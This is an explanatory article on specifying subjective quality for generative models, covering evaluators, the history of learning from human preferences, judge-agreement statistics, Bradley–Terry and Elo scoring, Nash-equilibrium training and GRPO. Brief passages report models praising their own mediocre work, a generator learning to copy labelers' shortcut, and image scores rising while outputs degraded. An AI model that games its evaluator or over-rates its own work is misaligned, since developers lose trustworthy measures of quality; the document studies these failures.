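# Specifying subjective quality for generative models with evaluators, reference sets and comparisons

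## Why subjective quality is hard to specify and how a generator is trained against an evaluator

Generative models produce text, images, music or designs in response to a request. Developers can check some of the results mechanically. If the request is for a program that sorts a list of names, a developer can run the program on a few hundred lists and compare each output with the correct order. Other requests, such as one for a museum's landing page (the first page visitors to its website see), have no correct result to compare with, so the developer needs another way to specify what "good" means.

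Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, tried nearly this request in an experiment he described in March 2026. He asked a Claude model to make a website for a Dutch art museum and had it revise the site in rounds. The ninth round produced a dark, polished and fairly conventional landing page. The tenth replaced it with a room drawn in perspective, with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways between galleries. Either could be good. A museum whose visitors mostly want the opening hours would probably choose the dark page, and one that wants people to wander might choose the room. A test suite can't determine which is better, because the request doesn't say what the page is for.

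The contrast with code is one of degree, since a program that passes its tests can still be very hard to read, and parts of a design can be checked mechanically. Thais Castello Branco, whose company Taste Labs supplies expert judgments of creative work to AI developers, argued in a talk written up as AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026) that alignment and some of the typography are close to objective, while style, fit and creativity are far from it. She added that the same slide could suit a startup and be quite wrong for a finance firm, and that today's good design may look dated in five years. She has a commercial interest in human judgment, but these observations don't depend on it.

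Requests of this kind are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort real chatbot queries and found 26,070 that have many good answers and 8,817 that do not. This three-to-one ratio can't be generalized to all AI use, because the sample included only short, single-turn English queries, some of which the researchers reworded for clarity.

### The generator, the evaluator and the reward

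The *generator* is the model that produces the output and that the developer wants to improve or steer. The *evaluator* is whatever judges that output, which can be a person, a program, a model trained for the purpose, a general language model with grading instructions, or some combination. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the generator to increase. For the sorting program, the evaluator is the set of tests, and the reward can be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For the museum page, somebody has to decide what the evaluator should look at before there can be a reward.

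Each round of training then starts with a prompt, here the museum request. The generator produces several pages, say four, which differ because a generative model picks each piece of its output partly at random. The evaluator gives them hypothetical scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. An algorithm adjusts the generator's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the choices that produced the 0.8 page become slightly more probable and those that produced the 0.3 page slightly less. After many thousands of rounds with different prompts, the generator produces more of what the evaluator scored highly, even without the evaluator.

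Rajasekaran's experiment used an evaluator to guide the generator but did not train it, so each new request would have started from the same model. A second Claude model opened each page in a browser, scored it on four criteria and wrote a critique, which went back to the generator as text. He ran 5 to 15 rounds per request, and a full run could take four hours. He separated the roles because models tended to praise their own work, even when a human could see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was lenient too, but he found it much easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own pages. The scores generally rose over the rounds, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which suggests that an evaluator's scores can diverge from the taste they are meant to represent.

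Developers change the weights in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the model further to imitate a chosen set of examples. For the museum task, they might gather a thousand pages that designers admire, each paired with a request. Training then makes each token (a short fragment of text) in an example page more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as an update per token. The method needs no evaluator during training, because all the judgment goes into choosing the examples. However, someone must already have made the good pages, and the method provides no way to mark a page as bad.

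*Reinforcement learning* works on the generator's own outputs and rewards or penalises each as a whole. The loop with the four museum pages works this way. The generator learns which of its attempts were better and which to avoid, and nobody has to supply a perfect page. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a checking program, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of evaluators for fiction, credits this method with much of the recent progress in both fields and points out that stories have no standard solution to check against. The learning algorithm can be the same for a story or a museum page, but there is no trustworthy source for the reward. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning first, to give the model a decent starting point, and then reinforcement learning.

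### How human comparisons entered training

The idea of learning a reward from people is older than deep learning's success with it. Modern practice descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested the idea on simulated robots and video games. The method was meant for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. No human can show the robot which torques to apply.

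Their system ran three processes at the same time. The robot acted in the simulation, at first at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A second neural network, the learned evaluator, was trained to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward for the robot's reinforcement learning. To turn choices into a numerical reward, the system used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that predicts the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their scores. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

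The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 choices, made in less than an hour. Over the same period it went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could have watched, so the learned evaluator had to judge in the person's place. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a short formula based on the robot's backward roll, height and joint movements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which called the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify", reports that this reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. The researchers made the 900 choices and judged the elegance themselves, but the result still shows that a person can convey a goal by choosing, without writing it down.

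Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a style that was either "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". Hired labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. When the model was tuned on 5,000 of these picks per style, labelers preferred it to the original 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. For happy text, they also preferred it 77% of the time to a version whose reward came from a ready-made measure of positivity, a program trained to recognise positive product reviews.

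Human choices were only part of the reward. The full formula was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where x is the passage, y the continuation and r the learned evaluator's score. The fraction compares how probable the continuation is under the model in training (π) with how probable it was under the original (ρ), and β sets the strength of the penalty. A continuation that the original model would hardly ever have written therefore loses reward. Labelers judged the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Half the definition of good writing in this experiment thus came from GPT-2 itself.

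The percentages should be read with care because the labelers who judged the final models came from the same pool whose choices had trained them. The summarization experiments showed the risk. Labelers strongly preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy, although the researchers thought the human-written reference summaries were better. The system had accurately fitted the labelers' notion of quality, or perhaps only a shortcut they used to work quickly.

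OpenAI used the same recipe, after supervised fine-tuning, to train InstructGPT in 2022 and then ChatGPT. According to Lambert, it is now one of several stages in building a language model, and the one that deals mostly with style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Two losses in a single score

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a number for each output. Scoring quality this way places every possible museum page on a single line, with a definite order and distance between any two pages. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single numerical function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms. Two of these are that the person can compare any two options, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods that the preferences people express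 as training data satisfy essentially none of the axioms, because they drift during labeling, depend on how the question is framed and are sometimes circular. The theorem also applies to only one decision-maker at a time, so it doesn't justify combining many people's preferences into one score.

A single number therefore loses information in two separate ways, which are easy to confuse. One is by merging qualities. Suppose a judge gives the dark museum page 9 for craft, 3 for originality and 8 for fit to the request, and gives the walk-through gallery 6, 9 and 5. Both total 20. If originality counts twice, the gallery wins by 29 to 23; if craft counts twice, the dark page wins by 29 to 26. The winner depends on the weights, even though the judge's opinions haven't changed, and the total alone doesn't show what was wrong with either page. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes training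 with explicit criteria, argues that single-number evaluators can hide which criterion drove a judgment, making faults hard to trace.

A judge who compares two outputs instead of scoring them still has to weigh one quality against another, but leaves no record of the weights. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported this difficulty in its summary experiments. A labeler may see clearly whether a summary is accurate and whether it repeats itself, yet have no obvious way to trade one fault against the other. Rajasekaran made his weights explicit, favouring overall design and originality over craft and usability because the model already did well on the latter two. That is a sensible way to steer a generator, though the weights reflect the model's weak spots more than what a museum's visitors would value.

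Averaging different people's ratings also loses information. Suppose half of a museum's visitors rate the dark page 9 and the gallery 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both pages average 6. A third page that everybody rates 6.5 would then have the highest average, and training would push the generator towards it, although every visitor likes one of the other pages far more. That can be the right outcome for a museum, which has one front page for everyone, but not for a model that designs for one customer at a time.

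Real judges do split in this way. For *DesignPref* (2025), 20 professional designers made 12,000 comparisons between screen designs, and their agreement was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their written reasons included different tastes for dark or bright colours and for dense or simple screens. Some disagreement is noise. Ziegler and his co-authors understood their own task as well as anyone could, yet they picked the same continuation or summary out of four only about 60% of the time. Low agreement alone therefore cannot show how much of the disagreement is taste and how much is error.

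Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each item, enough to see the spread, and found that existing evaluators tracked the average human rating less well where people disagreed. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that paper's separate claim that different models give much the same answers; they did not test the human ratings.)

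A score can combine different qualities without combining different people's tastes, and the reverse is also possible. When one designer gives each page a single mark, the mark combines several qualities but reflects only one person's taste. Averaging originality ratings from a hundred visitors combines their tastes but, more or less, no qualities. Separate scores for craft and originality therefore don't help a visitor whose taste is lost in the average, and a separate evaluator for each visitor can still leave it unclear why a page scored badly.

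### Where a specification can come from

Developers draw on five sources when they specify quality, often several at once. Human judges rate finished outputs. In pairwise comparisons, judges only choose the better of two outputs, and a formula turns many such choices into scores. Preference models are trained on people's choices to predict which output people would choose, so they can score far more outputs than anyone could read or watch. Reference collections contain good work that can serve as examples to imitate or as a standard to measure against. Written criteria describe the standard so that a person or a language model can apply it to each output. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a model's writing on criteria aligned with human experts.

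## Human judges and what their disagreement means

A museum that wants people to judge its candidate landing pages must decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to show the pages. Psychologists who study creativity face the same decisions, and many use the *Consensual Assessment Technique*, which Teresa Amabile formalised in 1982. Under this technique, a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers, working independently, agree that it is. The judges have no checklist, so their agreement is the main evidence that they are measuring anything.

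*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out rules for the technique that answer most of the museum's questions. Judges must know the field well enough to have formed their own sense of what is good in it, though they need not be accomplished makers. They work alone, without training or supplied criteria. They rate the works against each other, because amateur work would all score at the bottom of a scale that had masterpieces at the top. Each judge sees the works in a different random order, since a shared order can produce agreement that has nothing to do with the works. If the task is new, judges also rate technique and aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check that the creativity ratings don't just measure neatness.

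Evaluations of AI output usually keep independent judging and random order, and add blinding so that a judge's opinion of a company doesn't affect the score. They often drop the ban on training. In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, a study of art made with AI assistance, three experts judged alone and without knowing how each piece was made, but they first received rubrics and example works and held a practice session. In *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of Amabile's technique, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) point out that such training arguably contradicts the technique's theory. If a researcher has taught the judges to agree, their agreement no longer shows that experts see the same thing unprompted. Training makes sense when the standard is already known and the aim is to apply it consistently.

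### Experts or general users

Experts are scarce and expensive, so it matters whether other people can replace them. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 205 students each write a very short science-fiction poem in about ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The poets were harsher, averaging 3.1 against the students' 4.5, but it matters more that the two groups ordered the poems differently. The correlation between their ratings was about 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, so a generator trained on the students' ratings would learn a different standard from one trained on the poets'.

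The judges didn't have to explain their ratings, so the study can't show what the students were looking for. Written reasons would have helped, although they take time to write and people may not know exactly why they gave a rating.

The gap between experts and novices isn't always so wide. Cseh and Jeffries cite studies in which novices and critics ranked films very similarly, and in which experts and novices came closer on short stories than on poems. But Kaufman and colleagues mention an earlier study of student art in which ratings by experts and interested lay people were related for originality, but not for craftsmanship or quality. Craft is often treated as the objective part of creative work, but it may be objective only among people who have learned to judge it.

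The right choice of judges also depends on the purpose. Kaufman and colleagues compare the People's Choice Awards with the Academy Awards, and note that a studio trying to predict ticket sales might do better with the public as judges. A museum could ask visitors whether a page makes them want to come, and designers why the page looks cluttered.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who guess will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

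κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. Suppose two judges compare pairs of pages, each picks the left page half the time, and they agree on 70% of pairs. By chance, both would pick left on 25% of pairs and right on another 25%, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means the judges' agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

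A higher rate of raw agreement can reflect less agreement beyond chance. If two judges each pick the left page nine times out of ten, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.81 + 0.01), so agreement on 85% of pairs gives a kappa of only 0.17. This is one reason to shuffle which page appears on the left.

*Krippendorff's alpha* applies a similar correction to any number of judges, even when some skipped items or gave graded scores. *Kendall's W* measures how closely several judges' rankings match, from 0 to 1. It doesn't correct for chance, so five judges who rank at random will average 0.2.

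Creativity researchers often report something else, the reliability of the whole panel's average, and by convention they want at least 0.70. This number rises with the size of the panel. If r is the typical correlation between two judges, the reliability of n judges is

R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

In the poetry study, the students' average had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83. When Kaufman and colleagues adjusted both groups to ten judges, the reliability was 0.80 for the poets and 0.58 for the students. By the formula, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.29 between two poets and about 0.12 between two students. Six poets or 18 students would therefore be enough to reach 0.70. The two averages would then be equally stable, but they would still measure different things. High panel reliability is thus little evidence of whether two individuals share a taste, or whether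 the panel is the right one.

### The Human Creativity Benchmark

In June 2026, Hopkins and colleagues published the Human Creativity Benchmark, which tests whether professionals disagree in a predictable way. The researchers distinguish *convergent criteria*, on which competent judges tend to agree, from *divergent criteria*, on which judges legitimately differ. They expected the most agreement on prompt adherence (whether the output does what was requested) and the least on visual appeal, with usability in between.

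The study collected 5,940 pairwise judgments, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written reasons from 28 professionals, using 93 prompts. The released files are organised differently and list 95 prompts and 3,174 comparisons. The prompts covered advertising images, brand designs, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps, in three phases of work: ideation, where the model proposes a first direction; mockup, where it develops one; and refinement, where it edits towards a finished piece. Four models answered each prompt. A judge compared every pair of outputs, shown under code names and in random positions, and explained the resulting ranking. The judge then rated each output from 1 to 5 on adherence, usability and appeal. The judges came from Contra, a network for creative professionals that also uses its members' votes as data for training models, so Contra has a commercial interest in the value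 of expert judgment.

Hopkins and colleagues report that judges consistently agreed more on adherence than on appeal, and that they agreed strongly about plain failures such as illegible text. Once outputs were technically competent, judges more often explained their rankings by personal taste. However, the results section breaks its coefficients down by kind of work and phase, not by criterion, so they support the difference between adherence and appeal only indirectly.

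For advertising images, Kendall's W rose from 0.345 in ideation to 0.436 in mockup and 0.549 in refinement, while the share of comments that mentioned typography grew from 3% to about 34%. This fits the theory, since agreement grew as attention moved to things a judge can check. For landing pages, W fell from 0.484 to 0.293 and then recovered slightly to 0.333. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that all four models made acceptable pages by the refinement phase, so only taste separated them. That may be right, but the average ratings in that phase all lay between 3.9 and 4.4, and even judges with identical tastes would disagree more when the pages were nearly equally good, because small slips of attention would decide the order.

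Measured agreement also depends on the statistic. In the ideation phase for landing pages, where W was highest, Krippendorff's alpha computed separately for each model was between −0.06 and 0.08, about what guessing would produce. The judges probably agreed on which models were better but not on which of a given model's pages were better. A developer choosing a model needs the first kind of agreement, but training a generator on comparisons of its own outputs requires the second.

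Separate scales are useful because two models can score alike on one criterion and differently on another, even when judges agree on both. For refined advertising images, the image models Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image had nearly the same average on adherence, 4.00 and 4.03, but averaged 3.90 and 2.97 on appeal. A developer who looked only at adherence would have called them equal. The gap of almost a full point on appeal suggests that many judges found Seedream's images more attractive, so this case doesn't show that appeal is a matter of individual taste.

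In refinement, outputs that scored well on usability usually scored well on appeal too (a correlation of 0.82). Usable designs may be more attractive, or judges may have formed one overall impression and used it for both ratings. Usability ratings also predicted the rankings, with outputs rated 5 finishing in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those rated 1.

For landing pages, the best model changed with the phase. Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons in ideation, Gemini 3.1 Pro led in mockup with 69%, and Claude led again in refinement with 60%. Hopkins and colleagues state that no model led all three phases in any kind of work. This is true of head-to-head win rates, but using shares that add up to 1 across the four models, Gemini 3 Image led all three phases of brand design.

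### Testing whether a dataset holds a usable signal

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, May 2026), a dataset of professional judgments on AI-generated graphic design, compares criteria more directly. It isn't fully independent evidence, since the designers also came from Contra and two of the researchers worked on both projects. One group of five designers ranked designs on mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony, typographic craft and overall preference. A second group of five ranked them on whether the colours, the layout and the text matched the request, and also on overall preference. For each of the nine criteria, the designers saw 80 prompts, each with outputs from four image models, and compared all six possible pairs.

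Before training on such data, a developer should know whether it differs from random clicking. Zhu and colleagues applied three tests. The first uses *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of pairs two judges order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. When each judge ranks all four designs without ties, this works as in the kappa example above, so a tau of 0.4 would mean agreement on 70% of pairs.

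| Criterion | Mean tau | Pairs on which two designers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Text matches the request | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout matches the request | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference, second group | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference, first group | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colours match the request | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
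| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |

Judges agreed more than chance can explain on every criterion. Ranking the criteria by agreement mostly supports the split between convergent and divergent criteria, with text at the top and colour harmony at the bottom. But the differences are small, and mood ranks slightly above colour matching, even though a judge can check colour matching against the request. The two sets of criteria also had different judges, which may explain some of the gap. Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculation on other data and found 0.144 for people ranking sushi, 0.216 for films and 0.302 for the quality of photo-style images.

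The second test is how decisive the majorities were. All five designers agreed on 17% of pairs, four of them agreed on 36%, and the remaining 47% split three to two. Random votes would give 6%, 31% and 63%. Zhu and colleagues also report that a single designer matches the panel's majority 74% of the time, but that majority includes the designer's own vote, so even random votes would match it 69% of the time. If ties count as half a match, a designer matches the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

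The third test looks for cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Random judges would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts. The designers produced one on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion, and the difference from chance was statistically significant for four criteria. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common taste with individual noise, and that the data rule out factions. If so, methods that model separate tastes would find little.

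This conclusion is too strong. Suppose three designers always rank the outputs A, B, C, D and two always rank them D, C, B, A. The panel is split into two opposed factions, but no circle ever appears because the three outvote the two on every pair. The test can detect some mixtures of unrelated tastes, but not a consistent minority. In each group, one designer disagreed with the others across most criteria, and the test can't show whether that person was careless or had a different taste.

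There is some evidence that the designers weren't careless. No designer's choices went in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas random choices would do so in five out of eight sets of six comparisons. This doesn't show how stable their tastes are, because a designer who is consistent for two minutes might still choose differently next week.

The designers also marked whether each image contained no, minor or major "hallucinations", meaning elements that the request didn't call for. Alpha was only 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other, slightly lower than for their preferences, so judges don't necessarily agree on a criterion just because it refers to something checkable. Most of the disagreement was between "none" and "minor", and individual designers used "major" for anywhere from 3% to 26% of images. They applied different thresholds, which a clearer definition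 could partly fix.

### Treating disagreement as error, and keeping it

There is a good case for treating disagreement as error, since judges get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes the usual remedies, which are to take the majority's answer, have the judges discuss the item until they agree, or drop items that cause too much trouble. All of these assume that a right answer exists. Where it does, adding judges helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

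Kraus and Kroll argue that the assumption fails when people have to draw on their own experience and beliefs. There is then no true value for the average to approach, and a majority vote discards the minority's answers. They don't recommend trusting every response either, because even the most subjective data contain mistakes.

One solution is to interpret disagreement according to the kind of question. Judges can observe whether a museum page gives the opening hours, so if two of them disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Whether the page makes someone want to visit depends on the person, so the spread of answers is part of the result. Other questions fall in between, such as whether the most important item stands out. Guidelines can define these fairly well but not completely, so a developer can run a small pilot, read through the disagreements, clarify the instructions and see how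 much disagreement remains.

Sharper definitions tend to raise agreement. In *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, three expert players rated solutions to chess problems. Their reliability was 0.90 for correctness, 0.63 for originality, and 0.74 for whether a solution broke the usual rules of thumb, a question related to originality but more concrete. But the sharper question may no longer be the one that mattered. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers classifying violence on television worked so hard for agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would have agreed with.

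For questions of taste, a better check is to show the same judges some of the same pairs again after a delay. Judges who reverse many of their choices are adding noise, while those who repeat choices that go against the majority have a different taste, which more training or a longer discussion would only hide.

A developer may still have to average people's judgments. Kraus and Kroll did so themselves when they chose between two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a workplace chatbot, which could have only one filter. They asked 80 people, selected to resemble the chatbot's users, about 50 questions on which the filters disagreed. Agreement among the participants was low, with an alpha of only 0.21, but the average leaned towards the stricter filter, so they picked it. When a generator serves one customer at a time, developers can model individual taste instead, provided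 the data still record who chose what.

Recording disagreement also takes more judges than finding a favourite does. Contra promises at least three judges for each output. If an audience is evenly divided between two pages, three judges drawn from it will be unanimous a quarter of the time, which will make a divergent criterion look convergent. Five judges will be unanimous one time in sixteen.

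## Pairwise comparisons and how they become rankings and rewards

A judge who scores museum pages from 1 to 10 has to keep her standards steady. If she gets stricter during the afternoon, a page that would get a 7 at noon gets a 6 at four o'clock. When she compares two pages side by side, her strictness applies to both and cancels out.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, make this argument for writing, where a score of 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, make it for images that look alike. Neither team measured how consistent the same judges are when scoring and when comparing. Comparisons are noisy too, as the weak agreement between designers in the TASTE data showed. Comparing removes errors in the use of the scale, but a judge's choices will still change if her taste shifts over time.

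If she picks the dark page over the walk-through gallery, the comparison also doesn't record how much she prefers it, why, or whether she thinks either page is good. A graded answer can capture some of how strong her preference is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale used for early Claude models, which ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no neutral middle. But almost all developers reduce such answers to one chosen and one rejected output before training. Written reasons would help explain her choice, but few developers use them on a large scale.

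### Scores from wins and losses

The Bradley–Terry model recovers a kind of distance from many such choices. It gives each output a score s and predicts

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and the prediction approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The formula also works backwards. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, then

s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If page A beats page B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats page C in 7 of 10, the score gaps are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A should then lead C by 2.23, which corresponds to winning about 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Only the gaps matter, so the scores could be 0 for C, 0.85 for B and 2.23 for A, or all three could be 100 higher.

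This makes it possible to rank many outputs without comparing every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all. But ten comparisons are too few to estimate a win rate precisely, since a page with a true 60% chance of winning will win at least 8 out of 10 about one time in six.

The gap also measures how reliably people choose one page over another, not how strongly they prefer it. If two pages differ only by a spelling mistake in a headline, 99 people in 100 might choose the correct one. That gives a gap of 4.6, twice the gap between A and C, even though the mistake is minor and quick to fix.

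Public leaderboards often report *Elo* ratings, which come from chess. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, liken a learned reward to one of these ratings, and the formula is indeed the same apart from its units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B) / 400))

One Bradley–Terry unit equals about 174 Elo points, so A's lead over C is about 388 points.

| Elo gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated side |
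|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model that leads a leaderboard by 20 Elo points will lose almost half of its comparisons with the runner-up. Elo, the chess rating system, updates ratings after each game by a constant (often 32) times the difference between the actual and expected results. With a constant of 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the results at once gives ratings that don't depend on the order of the games.

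### When no set of scores fits

Suppose people do compare A with C, and C wins 6 times out of 10. A now needs a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible. The standard fitting method still returns scores. With ten comparisons per pair, A has 12 wins and B and C have 9 each, so B and C get equal scores and A scores 0.41 higher. The fitted model predicts that A will beat C 60% of the time, the reverse of what happened, and that B and C are evenly matched, although B won 7 of their 10 comparisons.

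Preferences that run in a circle like this are called *intransitive*. One person can have them by judging originality when comparing A with B, craft when comparing B with C, and fit to the request when comparing C with A. A group can also have them even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of a museum's visitors rank the pages A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's work on church elections in the thirteenth century. It proposes that language models similarly make circular choices because their answers mix several rankings that are each consistent.

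It is less clear how often cycles matter in practice. The designers in TASTE produced fewer cycles than random votes would have, and noise may have caused many of those that did appear. Noise could also explain the example above. If A's true win rate against C were 55%, C would still win at least 6 of 10 comparisons about a quarter of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong without any cycle. If A beat C 70% of the time instead of 90%, the order would still be right, but the gap between A and C would be smaller than the A–B and B–C gaps combined.

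*General preference models* do not reduce each output to a single score. The most direct kind reads both outputs together and estimates the probability that people would choose one over the other. It can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle, but it has to run once for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that runs once per output instead of once per pair and produces a short list of numbers for each. In the simplest case, the lists are (a, b) and (c, d), and the first output's lead over the second is ad − bc. Three outputs placed evenly around a circle of radius 1 then each beat the next one about 70% of the time. If every output has the same second number, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

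Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A fixed ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so most of the Bradley–Terry results were close to the best a fixed ranking can do. The experiment shows that their model can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common in real preferences.

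Results on ordinary data were mixed. On RewardBench, which tests whether an evaluator picks the better of two answers, the vector model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of evaluator to train a language model, with two algorithms and two evaluator sizes. After three rounds, the vector evaluator gave the higher win rate in all four settings, but the lower one in all four once the score was adjusted for model judges' tendency to favour long answers. In one setting, the language model's answers averaged 3,249 tokens when trained with the vector evaluator, against 1,969 with Bradley–Terry.

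### Training for the best mix

If C beats A, A beats B and B beats C, there is no best page to train towards. Munos and colleagues therefore changed the goal. They looked for a generator that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other generator, a condition known in game theory as a *Nash equilibrium*. In symbols, the goal is

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where π is the generator in training and π′ is its toughest opponent. A generator can meet this condition by mixing its outputs at random, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does. For the three pages, the right mix is A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. Any single page then wins exactly 50% against the mix. A generator trained on the fitted Bradley–Terry scores would be pushed towards A alone, which loses to C.

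*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that such a mix always exists. Social choice theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if one output beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so the method agrees with ordinary voting when there is a clear winner. Munos and colleagues argue that the mix also reflects a divided population better, because it changes gradually with the size of each group. The highest-scoring output can change abruptly when a group grows slightly. But a museum that needs a single front page can't publish a mix, and a visitor shown a random page from the mix may not get the one she likes.

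Training moves the generator toward the equilibrium by comparing its answers with an opponent's. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the generator's answer wins. In Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current and original generators. A penalty keeps the generator close to the original, as in Ziegler and colleagues' formula.

Practical versions have produced gains, but the gains are hard to attribute to the handling of cycles. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization. Their generator wrote several answers to each prompt, GPT-4o added its own and rated them all, and training used pairs with sufficiently different ratings. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4%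 for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o also judged the final test, which may have inflated the scores of models trained on its ratings, and each result comes from a single run. Because each answer received one rating, the pairs from a round of ratings couldn't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical method doesn't have the theory's guarantees.

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to image generators. The current model makes two images and a preference judgment picks the winner. The update then favours the winning image while keeping the new model close to both its previous version and the original. They report better results than earlier preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

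### Win rates as rewards

Comparisons can also guide ordinary reinforcement learning directly. Many developers use an algorithm called *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). The generator makes a group of outputs for one prompt, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training pushes the generator towards or away from that output.

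This rescaling can magnify trivial differences. Four images with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 give the same advantages, even if the evaluator can't reliably distinguish such similar images. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for a failure in training FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. With HPSv2 as the evaluator, the images became oversaturated from around step 160 while their scores kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

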